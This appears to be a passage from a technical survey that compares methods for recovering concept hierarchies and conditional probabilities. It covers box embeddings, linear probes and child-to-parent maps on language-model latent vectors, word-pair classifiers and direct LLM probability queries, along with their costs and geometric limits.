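*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) describes the closest counterpart to an entailment query in an ordinary latent space. The method compares concepts by their attributes, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs". Another language model, GPT-4o, proposes the attributes and marks which objects have them. A linear method then finds a direction for each attribute in the latent space of the model under study. A concept's profile lists how far its latent vectors extend along each direction, and is scaled to length 1.

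Writing a(m) and b(m) for the entries of concepts A and B for attribute m, the score for "A is a kind of B" is

inclusion = Σ w(m) s(a(m)) / Σ w(m), with w(m) = log(1 + exp(b(m)))

where s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The score is high if A has the attributes that matter most for B. Suppose the only attributes are flying and hunting, "bird" has the profile (1, 0) and "eagle" has (0.71, 0.71). The score for "an eagle is a bird" is 0.67 and the score for "a bird is an eagle" is 0.62, so the order is correct.

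The scores are not probabilities, however. Every entry of a profile lies between −1 and 1, so the score is always between 0.27 and 0.73. In this example, even "a bird is a bird" gets 0.65, less than "an eagle is a bird".

The score is still useful for detecting hierarchy. Using the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Xiong recovered relations between animals in WordNet with an F1 of 77.1, compared with 66.7 for a simpler method based on averages and 47.3 for random directions. F1 was lower for abstract terms, at 68.3 for events and 69.6 for cognition.

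### Mapping a concept to its parent

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, use the model's own computation. Given the text "Tokyo is part of", a language model turns its latent vector for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer into something close to its vector for "Japan" at a later one. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, approximates this step with a linear map:

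parent vector ≈ W × child vector + b

Applying an approximate inverse of the map to the vectors for "Japan" gives a direction for "part of Japan" in the space of child vectors. To find the parent of a new place, the method picks the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the place's latent vector. The relation is directed because the map runs from child to parent. The method outputs the name of one parent, without a probability.

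Sakata and colleagues tested four language models on hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For locations, they fitted the maps to places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on places in Asia and Africa. They used only facts that the model already answered correctly. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the method picks the right parent. To measure what they call causality, they subtract the direction for "part of France" from the vector for "Paris", add the one for "part of Germany", and check whether the model now prefers Germany. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

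| Method | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Average of child vectors | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The linear classifier did worse even though its training data included some of the test cases. Random directions of the same length changed the preferred parent in only about 0.1 per cent of cases.

A relation can be easy to decode but have little effect on the output, as Elazar and colleagues found for single concepts. For research topics, accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.69 across the four models, while causality was never above 0.19. The directions also depend on the domain. Maps fitted to one domain often found the right parents in another but changed the model's answers far less.

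Each level of the hierarchy has its own map, so the answers at different levels can disagree. For Leping, a city in China, the predicted chain ran through India to Eastern Asia, which doesn't contain India. For "dolphin", the chain ran correctly to "cetacean" but then incorrectly to "fish".

Sakata and colleagues also tested whether one edit changes more distant relations. They changed the direct parent of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco and then queried the model about the city's region and continent. The model now ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia. In a box space, moving the "Tiberias" box into the "Morocco" box would automatically have the same effect if the "Morocco" box lies inside the boxes for Morocco's region and continent.

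The edits worked less reliably across all locations. When the new country was on a different continent, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the new country in 30 per cent of cases, the new region in 56 per cent and the new continent in 63 per cent. If these figures cover the same places, the continent changed without the country in at least 33 per cent of cases, so the change does not simply spread from the edited relation to the broader ones. When the old and new countries shared a region or continent, the model still gave that region or continent in 85 per cent of cases.

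### Clusters and angles

Other geometric methods start from cosine similarity, which is the same in both directions. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026) builds a hierarchy from it by clustering. The method averages the vectors for each class, repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, and names each new group after the WordNet term with the closest vector. The tree has a direction only because the method places each merged group above its members. One tree built from images grouped birds and deer under "avifaunal", which applies only to birds.

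They tested the trees by sorting new images, starting at the top and choosing the closest branch at each step. Averaged over 13 models, this procedure was 94 per cent as accurate as the model's ordinary classification on a collection with 10 classes, and 26 per cent as accurate on ImageNet, which has 1,000. Vectors from the image half of the model gave better classification, while those from the text half gave trees that matched human taxonomies slightly better.

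The angle between two probes' weight vectors is another symmetric measure. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of six moral concepts, such as care and fairness, on the language model OLMo-2 1B. The average cosine between the six weight vectors was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and sentiment. The moral vectors therefore share something, although it could be emotional content rather than morality.

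Each probe had only 32 pairs of training sentences for a vector with 2,048 entries. To check that the directions were stable, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the pairs and retrained the probes 200 times. At the middle and later layers, the new directions nearly always had an average cosine above 0.8 with the originals. Moral psychology predicts that the six concepts divide into two groups, but the angles between the concepts' directions did not reproduce this division. The test could not have reached the usual level of statistical significance, because there are only ten ways to divide six concepts into two groups of three.

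The choice of negative examples can affect the cosine between probes more than the choice of concepts does. In the comparison above, each probe had its own matched neutral sentences as negative examples. When six non-moral probes shared the same neutral sentences, their average cosine was 0.53, twice the figure for the moral probes.

The angle between two concepts gives a conditional probability only with further assumptions. If latent vectors were spread evenly in all directions and each concept applied to half of them, concepts A and B at an angle of θ degrees would have P(A|B) = 1 − θ/180. A cosine of 0.26, which is an angle of 75 degrees, would then give a probability of 0.58, compared with a baseline of 0.5. Real latent vectors are not spread evenly, and most concepts apply to far fewer than half of them, so in practice a researcher has to count how often A applies among the vectors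 to which B applies.

### Classifiers trained on pairs of words

A more direct approach is to train a classifier to predict from two words' vectors whether the first word entails the second. *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) tested such classifiers on five collections of word pairs, using several kinds of word vector built from Wikipedia.

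The classifiers partly memorised words. If most training pairs that end in "animal" are true, a classifier can learn to accept anything followed by "animal". On one collection, a classifier given only the identity of the second word reached an F1 score of 0.960, and adding word vectors did not raise the score.

Levy and colleagues then made sure no word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. On four of the five collections, classifiers that used only the second word's vector came within 5 points of the best ones. On two collections, plain cosine similarity beat every trained classifier.

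They concluded that the classifiers had learned which words are typical hypernyms. To confirm this, they recombined the words of true pairs into false ones, such as "banana" and "animal". The classifiers accepted false pairs at about 0.935 times the rate at which they accepted true ones. A classifier that recognised 80 per cent of true pairs would therefore accept about 75 per cent of the false ones.

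The failure follows from the form of a linear classifier. If it receives the two vectors x and y side by side, its score is

score(x, y) = u · x + w · y + c

Each word contributes separately, so swapping the second words of two pairs leaves the total unchanged:

score(dog, animal) + score(banana, fruit) = score(dog, fruit) + score(banana, animal)

If the classifier gives both true pairs a positive score, at least one of the false pairs must get a positive score too. Levy and colleagues added a term for the similarity of the two words, which lowered the ratio from 0.935 to 0.618 but improved overall performance only a little. They suspect that the vectors themselves lack the information. For the phrase "animals such as dogs", the word vectors record that "animals" occurs before "such" and "dogs" after it, but not that the two words occurred in the same phrase.

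The method of Sakata and colleagues passes a similar test. When they shuffled the correct parents among the test cases, accuracy across the four models fell from 0.74–0.84 to below 0.02. A method that only picked typical parents would have scored about the same with either set of answers. Relations between concepts can therefore be recovered from the latent vectors of recent language models, even though the earlier classifiers failed to find them in word vectors.

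### What each method needs and what it can reveal

| Method | Does order matter? | Result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box query | Yes | Probability | Boxes already fitted to counts |
| Co-firing rate | Yes | Frequency | Two detectors and a collection of inputs |
| Right-angle condition | Yes | Whether one concept falls under the other | A vector for each concept |
| Inclusion score | Yes | Score from 0.27 to 0.73 | Labelled attributes |
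| Child-to-parent map | Yes | One parent | Known child–parent pairs |
| Clustering | Only in the finished tree | Tree | Examples of each class |
| Angle between probes | No | Cosine | Two trained probes |
| Pair classifier | Yes | Yes or no | Labelled pairs, with new words for testing |

Of the latent-space methods, only the co-firing rate directly estimates the quantity a box query returns, but that is enough to show that calling the recovery of relations from latent vectors "infeasible" is wrong. Whether it is fair to call it "computationally expensive" depends on how many pairs someone asks about and how much of the computation is already done.

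The boxes have the advantage that containment carries over from one level of a hierarchy to the next, which separate probes and maps do not guarantee. Absorption can also make co-firing rates inconsistent.

With latent vectors, a researcher can repeat a count on photographs from another hospital or city, at another layer, or after further training, and see whether the relation has changed. A concept space gives the same answer until someone refits its boxes. A researcher can also edit a latent vector and observe what the model does next, as with Tiberias. An entailment query cannot provide this kind of evidence because it takes no input and produces no prediction that an edit could change.

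## The cost of asking about every pair

An entailment query takes so little computation that a program can run one for every pair of concepts in a vocabulary. Each query takes about ten operations per dimension, or about 500 for a space with 50 dimensions, if each smoothing of a length counts as one operation.

A vocabulary of n concepts has n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The table shows how long it would take to query every pair in three of the spaces that Geng and Tang built, assuming a processor that performs a billion operations a second.

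| Concept space | Concepts | Ordered pairs | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 68 | 4,556 | 0.002 seconds |
| CLEVR, COCO and GQA combined | 130 | 16,770 | 0.008 seconds |
| WordNet nouns | 10,765 | 115,874,460 | 58 seconds |

Reading the answers takes much longer than computing them. At one answer per second, a person would need nearly four years to read the WordNet answers, so a program would have to pick out the ones worth reading.

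### A table of counts is often smaller

Anyone who can fit a concept space in this way already knows how many objects have each concept and how many have each pair of concepts, and these counts are enough to answer every query. For n concepts, there are n(n + 1)/2 counts. A space with 50 dimensions stores 100 numbers per concept, or 100n in total, so the table of counts is smaller when there are fewer than 199 concepts.

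| Vocabulary | Concepts | Numbers in the count table | Numbers in the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 15 | 120 | 1,500 |
| GQA | 68 | 2,346 | 6,800 |
| Combined | 130 | 8,515 | 13,000 |
| WordNet nouns | 10,765 | 57,947,995 | 1,076,500 |

Querying the table takes one division and returns the exact counted probability, which the boxes only approximate. For GQA, the table is smaller and faster than the concept space fitted to it, and it matches the labels more closely.

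The space would need 17 or fewer dimensions to be smaller than the GQA table. Geng and Tang tried 24, 50 and 96. With 24 dimensions, the mean average precision of their image model on GQA attributes fell from 0.352 to 0.213. This score is 1 if every object with an attribute ranks above every object without it. The score measures how well the model recognises attributes in photographs, so it doesn't show how many dimensions the boxes need to match the counts.

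For the WordNet nouns, the space is 54 times smaller than the full table. But most entries in that table would be 0, because in a strict hierarchy two nouns share instances only if one falls under the other, and a program can leave the zeros out. If each noun has about ten general terms, the average for WordNet as a whole, a list of the non-zero pairs would need roughly 330,000 numbers, about a third as many as the space.

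### What a fitted space can add

One possible benefit is smoothing. If a concept applies to only five objects and two of them are red, the counts give a probability of 0.4, and one more red object would raise it to 0.5. A model with fewer adjustable numbers than there are counts has to reuse patterns across concepts, which can average out this noise. But the GQA space has nearly three times as many numbers as the count table, so its size does not force it to smooth. Geng and Tang also removed the rarest attributes, for which smoothing would have mattered most. Some of these had only a few dozen examples.

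A space can also estimate probabilities for pairs that nobody had a chance to observe. "Fluffy" comes from the COCO labels and "snow" from the GQA labels, so no object could have both, and the table gives a probability of 0 that snow is fluffy. The same is true of 4,050 of the 8,385 unordered pairs in the combined vocabulary, or 48 per cent. A space could do better if training skipped these pairs and positioned the boxes using their other relations. If negative sampling includes these pairs, the boxes learn the same false zeros.

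The clearest advantage of a concept space is that it can represent new photographs and sentences, which a table of counts cannot. Geng and Tang trained one projection model on images and another on English descriptions, without any joint training, and could tell with 95.5 per cent accuracy whether an image and a description matched. This is a good reason to build a concept space, but it is unrelated to how much work it takes to ask about two concepts.

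### The same questions put to latent vectors

The GQA training set has 78,898 objects, and the larger of the two image networks computes 768 numbers for each. At four bytes per number, the latent vectors take up 242 megabytes, which fits easily in a laptop's memory.

Running the network takes more computation than any other step in probing latent vectors. Geng and Tang pass the same objects through the same network ten times to train their projection model for images. Each training pass takes roughly three times as much computation as computing the vectors alone, because it also computes how to adjust the weights. Collecting the latent vectors once should therefore take about a thirtieth as much computation as training the projection model.

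The next step is to train 68 linear probes, which have 52,292 parameters in total. Applying all of them to every object takes about 4.1 billion multiplications. Even if training needed 100 passes with twice as many operations each, it would finish in under 15 minutes at a billion operations a second. Counting how often each pair of probes fires together then takes 180 million comparisons, or about a fifth of a second. This produces another table of 2,346 counts, from which a program can compute any co-firing rate with one division.

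So one can answer all 4,556 questions from latent vectors, using the same data and modest equipment. Once the counting is done, each answer takes less computation than a box query.

Geng and Tang's claim holds in a narrower sense. Someone with only a trained network must collect inputs, label them, run the network and train two probes before they can check one pair of concepts. With a finished concept space, the same check takes less than a microsecond. But building the space also required labels and training, which this comparison leaves out.

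The claim is also fairer for large vocabularies. At 250 labelled examples per probe, the number that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found to be nearly enough, 10,765 concepts would require 2.7 million examples. Counting every pair over 78,898 objects would take 76 minutes at the speed assumed above, compared with 58 seconds for the boxes. That is still easy for a computer, so labelling would be the main burden.

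### Asking a language model in words

Another option is to ask a language model how likely an object is to be white if it is snow. This needs no labelled photographs or training, but each ordered pair takes a separate call to the model. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports the cost of asking each of several models 1,590 probability questions. The table scales those costs up in proportion to the number of calls.

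| Model | 4,556 pairs | 16,770 pairs | 116 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $1.50 | $5.50 | $38,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $11 | $42 | $289,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $50 | $186 | $1.3 million |
| Grok 4.7 | $202 | $743 | $5.1 million |

These cost estimates are probably too high, because Potash's questions included records to read, and a short question about two concepts would not. Much of the difference in cost between models comes from how much they reason before answering. Grok 4.7 used about 7,200 reasoning tokens per answer, and GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400. The first three models also ran at a half-price batch rate. For a vocabulary the size of GQA's, all of these costs are small compared with the cost of labelling thousands of objects.

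The model's answers reflect what it has learned about snow in general, while the GQA counts show how often annotators labelled snow as white.

### Do the answers fit together?

Any set of probabilities should satisfy

P(A|B) P(B) = P(B|A) P(A)

Boxes and counts automatically satisfy this rule because both directions use the same overlap. A language model that answers each question separately may break it. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that such answers often violated the rules of probability in ways that resembled human mistakes.

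Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested the rule in the form of a ratio. For two classes c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, it becomes

P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x) = P(x|c₁) P(c₁) / (P(x|c₂) P(c₂))

In one example, the classes are Jane Austen and William Shakespeare as a person's favourite author, and the evidence is that the person prefers "social observers". The researchers ran the model separately for each probability and calculated it from the probabilities the model gave to the words. They then compared how far the evidence shifted the odds between Austen and Shakespeare with how far it should have shifted them, given the model's other answers.

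Over 6,460 comparisons per model, the correlation between the two shifts ranged from 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a model with 15 billion parameters. The shifts went in roughly the right direction but were too small, though larger models did better. Even in the best case, when the model's own probabilities implied a tenfold change in the odds, the odds typically changed about threefold. Imran and colleagues didn't test models that had been further trained as assistants, so current assistants may behave differently.

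Potash tested current assistants on a related rule. A model's direct answer for P(A) should equal the value computed from its separate answers about B:

P(A) = P(A|B) P(B) + P(A|not B) P(not B)

The two values differed by 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three of the other models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had substantial inconsistencies that persisted across three wordings of the same question, so averaging repeated answers would not remove them. The gaps nearly disappeared in simple problems that stated every probability, and were generally wider when the problem used words such as "usually". A bare question about snow and white also contains no numbers, so it is closer to the problems with wider gaps.

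In every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Someone querying concept pairs could therefore use the rule to find doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones.

Asking related questions together also helps. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related future events. They checked, among other rules, that an event was never rated more likely than a broader event that includes it, just as "dog" cannot be more common than "animal". When each question had its own conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. However, these groups of questions were small, and asking about all 4,556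 GQA pairs in one conversation would take about 137,000 tokens, at 30 tokens per pair.

Enforcing Bayes' rule, rather than relying on the model to follow it, takes about half as many questions as asking about every pair in both directions. For 68 concepts, one question per concept and one per unordered pair makes 2,346 questions, and the rule then gives the other direction of each pair. But any errors in the model's answers carry over into the calculation. If a model's estimates were 1 for P(animal|dog), 0.06 for P(dog) and 0.05 for P(animal), the calculated P(dog|animal) would be 1.2, which is impossible. Results between 0 and 1 could also be inaccurate. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found that updates that broke Bayes' rule often worked better in practice than exact calculation from a model's own probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities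 were wrong.

### What has to happen before the first query

Each of these methods needs a vocabulary, and all but the language model need labelled examples. Checking all 68 GQA concepts on all 78,898 objects would take 5.4 million judgements, or about 1,500 hours at one per second. Fitting the GQA boxes, by comparison, takes only about 620 small updates. Annotators save time by listing only what they notice. Geng and Tang describe the lack of accurately labelled data as a major bottleneck and report substantial noise in the COCO and GQA labels even after cleaning.

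Adding a concept requires repeating some of this work. Adding "wet" to the GQA vocabulary, for example, would require asking a language model 136 new questions, which would cost about 34 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol. For the other methods, someone first has to check the objects for wetness. The count table then gains 69 numbers. The latent-vector method needs one new probe, which can use the stored vectors, and the other 68 probes stay as they are.

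A concept space is harder to extend than a set of probes. If the existing boxes stay fixed, a new concept such as "wet" may have no position that gives the right overlap with all of them. If the boxes move, the answers to old queries change, and the projection models may need retraining because they learned to match the old positions.

Ji, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy Maintenance in the Wild over Evolving Scholarly Data*, deal with this problem in a box space for research topics, where new papers keep introducing new terms. A network turns the name of a term into a box, so a new term gets a position immediately. They update the network by training it on the new relations and a small, representative selection of old ones, which was 3.1 times faster than retraining on everything. Rebuilding the whole taxonomy raised the cost by up to 3.9 times, while merging in a taxonomy of the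 new papers reduced performance by 14 to 18 per cent. Their boxes only have to record which term falls under which, so the results don't show how well a space fitted to probabilities would work after the same kind of updating.

### When transitivity saves queries

If every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, there is no need to ask whether every dog is an animal. In *Sorting and Selection in Posets*, Daskalakis, Karp and colleagues (2007) worked out how many queries this kind of inference can save. A poset, or partially ordered set, is a collection in which some pairs may have no order. The order must be transitive, as in the dog example, and no element can come before itself. Each query takes two elements and returns which is higher, or that neither is.

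One method sorts the elements into chains and places each new element by binary search. Take the chain white-eyed vireo, vireo, songbird, bird, vertebrate, animal, organism, and suppose the new concept is "perching bird". The first question compares it with "bird", in the middle. Perching birds are birds, so they must also be vertebrates, animals and organisms. The second question compares it with "vireo". Vireos are perching birds, so white-eyed vireos are too. The third question compares it with "songbird", which determines its position after three questions instead of seven.

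How many queries can be avoided depends on the width w of the order, which is the size of the largest group in which no concept falls under another. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the number of queries needed for n concepts grows in proportion to n(w + log n). For 10,765 concepts and a width of 10, this is about 250,000 queries, ignoring a constant factor, compared with 58 million unordered pairs. If the width has no limit, the worst case requires a query for every pair.

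Concept taxonomies tend to be wide. Mei and colleagues' 366 bird concepts include 200 kinds of bird, none of which falls under another, so the width is at least 200. The formula then gives about 76,000 queries, more than the 66,795 unordered pairs.

If the taxonomy is a tree and the general concepts have already been placed, a questioner can also place a new concept by starting at the top and asking only about the immediate subtypes of the last concept that got a "yes". If each concept has about ten immediate subtypes, placing one among 10,765 takes around 40 questions, or about 430,000 for the whole vocabulary. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price per call, that would cost about $1,100, compared with $144,000 for one question per unordered pair.

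None of this works for graded probabilities, because they are not transitive. Suppose a collection has 1,000 birds, of which 950 can fly and 20 are penguins. P(bird|penguin) is 1 and P(flies|bird) is 0.95, but P(flies|penguin) is 0. The first two values put a limit on the third only when the middle concept is not much more common than the first:

P(C|A) ≥ P(B|A) − (1 − P(C|B)) × P(B)/P(A)

For a group that makes up half of the birds, the limit is 1 − 0.05 × 2, so at least 90 per cent of that group can fly. For penguins, the limit is 1 − 0.05 × 50, or −1.5, so it doesn't rule out any percentage.

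Counting any probability above 0.9 as an entailment does not solve the problem, because "penguin" would entail "bird" and "bird" would entail "flies", but "penguin" would not entail "flies". GQA also has few exact entailments, because each object has only one category. Someone has to count or ask about each pair to find out how often buildings are old or buses are orange.

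## Relations that boxes cannot represent or report wrongly

Boxes give the correct probability for every pair of CLEVR concepts, and for combinations of three or more, when colour, shape, material and size each have their own dimension. For example, the share of cubes that are both blue and metal is 1/8 × 1/2, or 1/16. Few real collections are this regular, and boxes cannot reproduce some patterns no matter how long they are trained.

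### Complements and unions

"Not red" is a single box if "red" is at either end of the row of eight colour slices, and two separate pieces if "red" is anywhere else. Similarly, "red or blue" is a box only if the two slices are neighbours, and only 7 of the 28 possible pairs are neighbours.

A program can still compute the probability of such a combination by adding and subtracting volumes. For example, P(cat or dog|indoors) is P(cat|indoors) plus P(dog|indoors), minus P(cat and dog|indoors). But the number of volumes can double with each excluded attribute, so finding the share of metal objects that have none of ten other attributes may take 1,024 volumes, one for each subset of the ten. Vilnis and colleagues train on single concepts and pairs because the probability of a full set of labels involves many such exclusions and is usually intractable.

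The missing region matters more when the vocabulary includes the union as its own concept. Suppose "pet" means "cat or dog", and the "cat" box runs from 0 to 0.2 in both of two dimensions, while the "dog" box runs from 0.3 to 0.5. Their total area is 0.08, but the smallest box enclosing both has an area of 0.25. If "pet" gets that box, the probability that a pet is a cat or a dog is 0.32 instead of 1.

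Vilnis and colleagues argue that a knowledge graph often doesn't need true complements. For example, "mortal" and "immortal" are not complements, because the concept "colour" is neither. In CLEVR, the complement of "metal" is "rubber", which is already in the vocabulary and so has its own box.

### Three boxes that overlap in pairs

If every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a common region, whatever the number of dimensions. Mathematicians call this Helly's property. In one dimension, the boxes are intervals. If every two intervals overlap, none starts after another has ended, so the latest start comes before the earliest end, and every point between the two lies in all the intervals. Two boxes overlap only if their intervals overlap in every dimension, so the same argument works in each dimension. Taking one common point per dimension gives the coordinates of a point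 that lies in every box.

Many real concepts overlap in pairs but have no member in common. In *Trustworthy Knowledge Base Embeddings*, Leemhuis and Kutz (2025) give the example of "flying", "aquatic" and "mammal". Bats are flying mammals, dolphins are aquatic mammals, and flying fish are aquatic animals that, loosely speaking, fly, but no animal is all three. They also mention drugs that are safe in pairs but have severe side effects when a patient takes all three.

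A small example shows how large the error can be:

| Concept | First dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| B | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 |
| C | 0.25 to 1.25 | 1/3 to 4/3 |

Boxes A, B and C each have an area of 1. A and B overlap by 0.5 × 1, and C overlaps each of them by 0.75 × 2/3. All three overlaps equal 0.5, so every pair query returns 0.5. All three boxes share an area of 0.5 × 2/3, so P(A and B|C) is 1/3.

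In another set of 300 objects, 100 have only A and B, 100 have only B and C, and 100 have only A and C. Each concept applies to 200 objects and each pair to 100, so all the pair probabilities are again 0.5. But no object has all three concepts, so the true value of P(A and B|C) is 0.

A different collection could have 100 objects with all three concepts, 100 with only A, 100 with only B and 100 with only C. The pair probabilities would still be 0.5, but P(A and B|C) would also be 0.5. The pair data are therefore compatible with any value from 0 to 0.5, and the 1/3 comes from the position of the boxes. For queries about three or more concepts, the answers computed from boxes like those of Vilnis and colleagues are consistent with one another, but they can be wrong even when the pair probabilities are correct.

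The boxes also get the baselines wrong. In the collection of 300 objects, each concept applies to 2/3 of the objects and each pair to 1/3. Suppose boxes in a space of volume 1 matched these figures, and let t be the volume common to all three. The volume covered by at least one box would then be

3 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 + t = 1 + t

Every two boxes overlap, so t is greater than 0 and the boxes would cover more than the whole space. Therefore, no arrangement of boxes can match both the single and the pair probabilities.

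The boxes in the table match only the conditional probabilities. The smallest box that contains them has an area of 2, so each concept has a probability of at most 0.5. If that box is the whole space, the probability of A is 0.5 whether or not B is known to apply, as if the two were unrelated. In the data, knowing that B applies lowers the probability of A from 0.67 to 0.5. Geng and Tang's training objective would not detect this error because it compares only conditional probabilities.

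The problem is much smaller for concepts that rarely occur together. Suppose there are three boxes of equal size, and each pair should overlap in only 1 per cent of a box's volume. In three dimensions, each pair can have its narrowest overlap in a different dimension. The region common to all three then takes up about 0.00005 of each box. The boxes still cannot represent the rule that no object has all three concepts, but the numerical error is negligible for most purposes.

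The common region can also affect how the system handles new inputs, because Geng and Tang train each projection model to place an object where the boxes for all its concepts overlap. If the boxes for "flying", "aquatic" and "mammal" overlap in pairs, a photograph could land in the region for a flying aquatic mammal, and nothing in the geometry would mark that region as impossible.

### What smoothing does to the answers

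The smoothing that helps train disjoint boxes also changes the probabilities that queries return. Geng and Tang use the softplus function with the blurring parameter t set to 1. They divide each smoothed length by a constant, which cancels out in a conditional probability.

Suppose box B has a side of 2 in one dimension and lies inside box A in all the others. The other dimensions then contribute a factor of 1, and P(A|B) depends only on the dimension that remains:

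| Overlap in that dimension | Exact P(A\|B) | Smoothed P(A\|B) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (B lies inside A) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.617 |
| 0 (the boxes touch) | 0 | 0.326 |
| −1 (a gap of 1) | 0 | 0.147 |
| −4 (a gap of 4) | 0 | 0.009 |

With a gap of 1, the ratio is log(1 + e⁻¹)/log(1 + e²), or about 0.147, even though the boxes are disjoint. The error shrinks quickly when there are gaps in several dimensions. If B misses A by 1 in each of three dimensions, the probability is 0.147³, or about 0.003.

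The error also depends on the size of the boxes relative to the smoothing. When the gap is half as long as the side, the smoothed probability is 0.81 for a side of 0.2 and about 0.000002 for a side of 20. Geng and Tang don't report typical box sizes, so their results don't show how strongly the smoothing affects their space.

Smoothed probabilities may not add up correctly either. Suppose "cube" has a side of 2 in the dimension for materials, with "metal" covering one half of it and "rubber" the other. Each should have a probability of 0.5 given "cube", but smoothing gives each 0.617, for a total of 1.23. The exact arrangement for CLEVR is therefore only approximate once the lengths are smoothed.

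Training can correct the individual numbers because it fits the smoothed probabilities to the targets, but the boxes then no longer show the relation directly. For example, if the "cube" box had a side of 2 and lay about 1.19 from the "blue" box in one dimension, the smoothed probability of "blue" given "cube" would be the correct 0.125, but anyone who inspected the corners would conclude that no cube is blue.

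Gumbel boxes have the opposite problem, because they can understate containment. If two concepts have identical boxes, each should entail the other with probability 1, but the Gumbel formula makes the overlap of two identical boxes smaller than either box. With a side of 0.4 and a spread of 0.1, the probability is only 0.57 in one dimension, and each further dimension of the same size multiplies it by 0.57. An inner box needs a clear margin on every side before the probability comes close to 1.

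Dasgupta and colleagues also examined two approximations in their method. The first ignores the boundary of the space, which gives boxes near the edge too much volume. The second divides one average volume by another instead of averaging the ratio, which they found consistently makes the conditional probability too low. They suggest this second error may make it easier for the model to assign very small probabilities.

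### The drop in accuracy at 96 dimensions

Geng and Tang tested whether the number of dimensions matters by training concept spaces with 24, 50 and 96 dimensions, then an image projection model for each. Accuracy in the table is how often the model identifies an object's category or, for CLEVR, its attributes. Precision is the mean average precision for attributes.

| Collection and measure | 24 dimensions | 50 dimensions | 96 dimensions |
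|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, accuracy | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.929 |
| COCO, accuracy | 0.959 | 0.957 | 0.561 |
| COCO, precision | 0.572 | 0.590 | 0.560 |
| GQA, accuracy | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.615 |
| GQA, precision | 0.213 | 0.352 | 0.323 |

Going from 50 to 96 dimensions cut category accuracy on COCO from 0.957 to 0.561. Geng and Tang suggest that more dimensions make the geometry more complex and the space therefore harder to learn, which may lead to diminishing returns or overfitting.

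The drop must come from how the boxes or the projection model were trained, because a space with 96 dimensions can represent everything a space with 50 can. Any 50-dimensional space can be copied into the larger one by giving every box the same full length in the 46 extra dimensions. Each extra dimension then contributes a factor of 1, so every answer stays the same.

The loss functions suggest one possible cause. If an object's box lies 90 per cent inside a concept's box in every dimension, the probability is 0.005 in 50 dimensions but only 0.00004 in 96. The loss for categories uses these probabilities directly, so it gives little indication of which category to favour when they are all close to 0. The loss for attributes uses the logarithm of the probability when an attribute applies, which still distinguishes between very small values. This would fit the much larger fall in category accuracy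 than in attribute precision, but nobody has tested it.

Geng and Tang used the same training settings and number of steps for all three sizes. They did not test whether a different learning rate, larger starting boxes or longer training would restore the accuracy at 96 dimensions. They also reported no training accuracy, which would help to identify overfitting, and no comparison of entailment probabilities with the counts at each size. Their training procedure works poorly for recognising objects in 96 dimensions, but the experiment does not show whether the answers to entailment queries also get worse.

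### Ontologies that no box embedding can satisfy

Logicians study a related question about all-or-nothing relations. They start with a knowledge base, which combines facts about individuals, such as "Flipper is a dolphin", with an ontology of general rules, such as "every dolphin is a mammal". Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Base Embeddings*, define several properties that an embedding of such statements should have:

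| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Soundness | If an embedding satisfies the statements, they are consistent |
| Completeness | Every consistent set of statements has an embedding that satisfies it |
| Entailment closure | The embedding satisfies everything that follows from the statements |
| Weak faithfulness | Everything that holds in the embedding is consistent with the statements |
| Strong faithfulness | Everything that holds in the embedding follows from the statements |

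Faithfulness here means how well an embedding matches the statements it is meant to represent, regardless of whether a neural network uses the embedding.

An embedding method can even be unsound, meaning that its embeddings can satisfy statements that contradict each other. For example, a knowledge base might contain the rule that unicorns do not exist and the fact that Amalthea is a unicorn. No embedding should satisfy both, but ELEm, which represents concepts and individuals as balls, can give both "unicorn" and "Amalthea" an empty ball. An empty set lies inside every set, so the embedding satisfies both statements. The box method BoxEL avoids this by representing each individual as a point, which cannot be empty.

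Bourgaux and colleagues examined nine methods, including several based on boxes. The two with the most of these properties had no implementation. Most of the difficulties came from rules stating that concepts or relations exclude each other. Such rules are common in practice. Wikidata, for example, has hundreds of constraints stating that two properties conflict.

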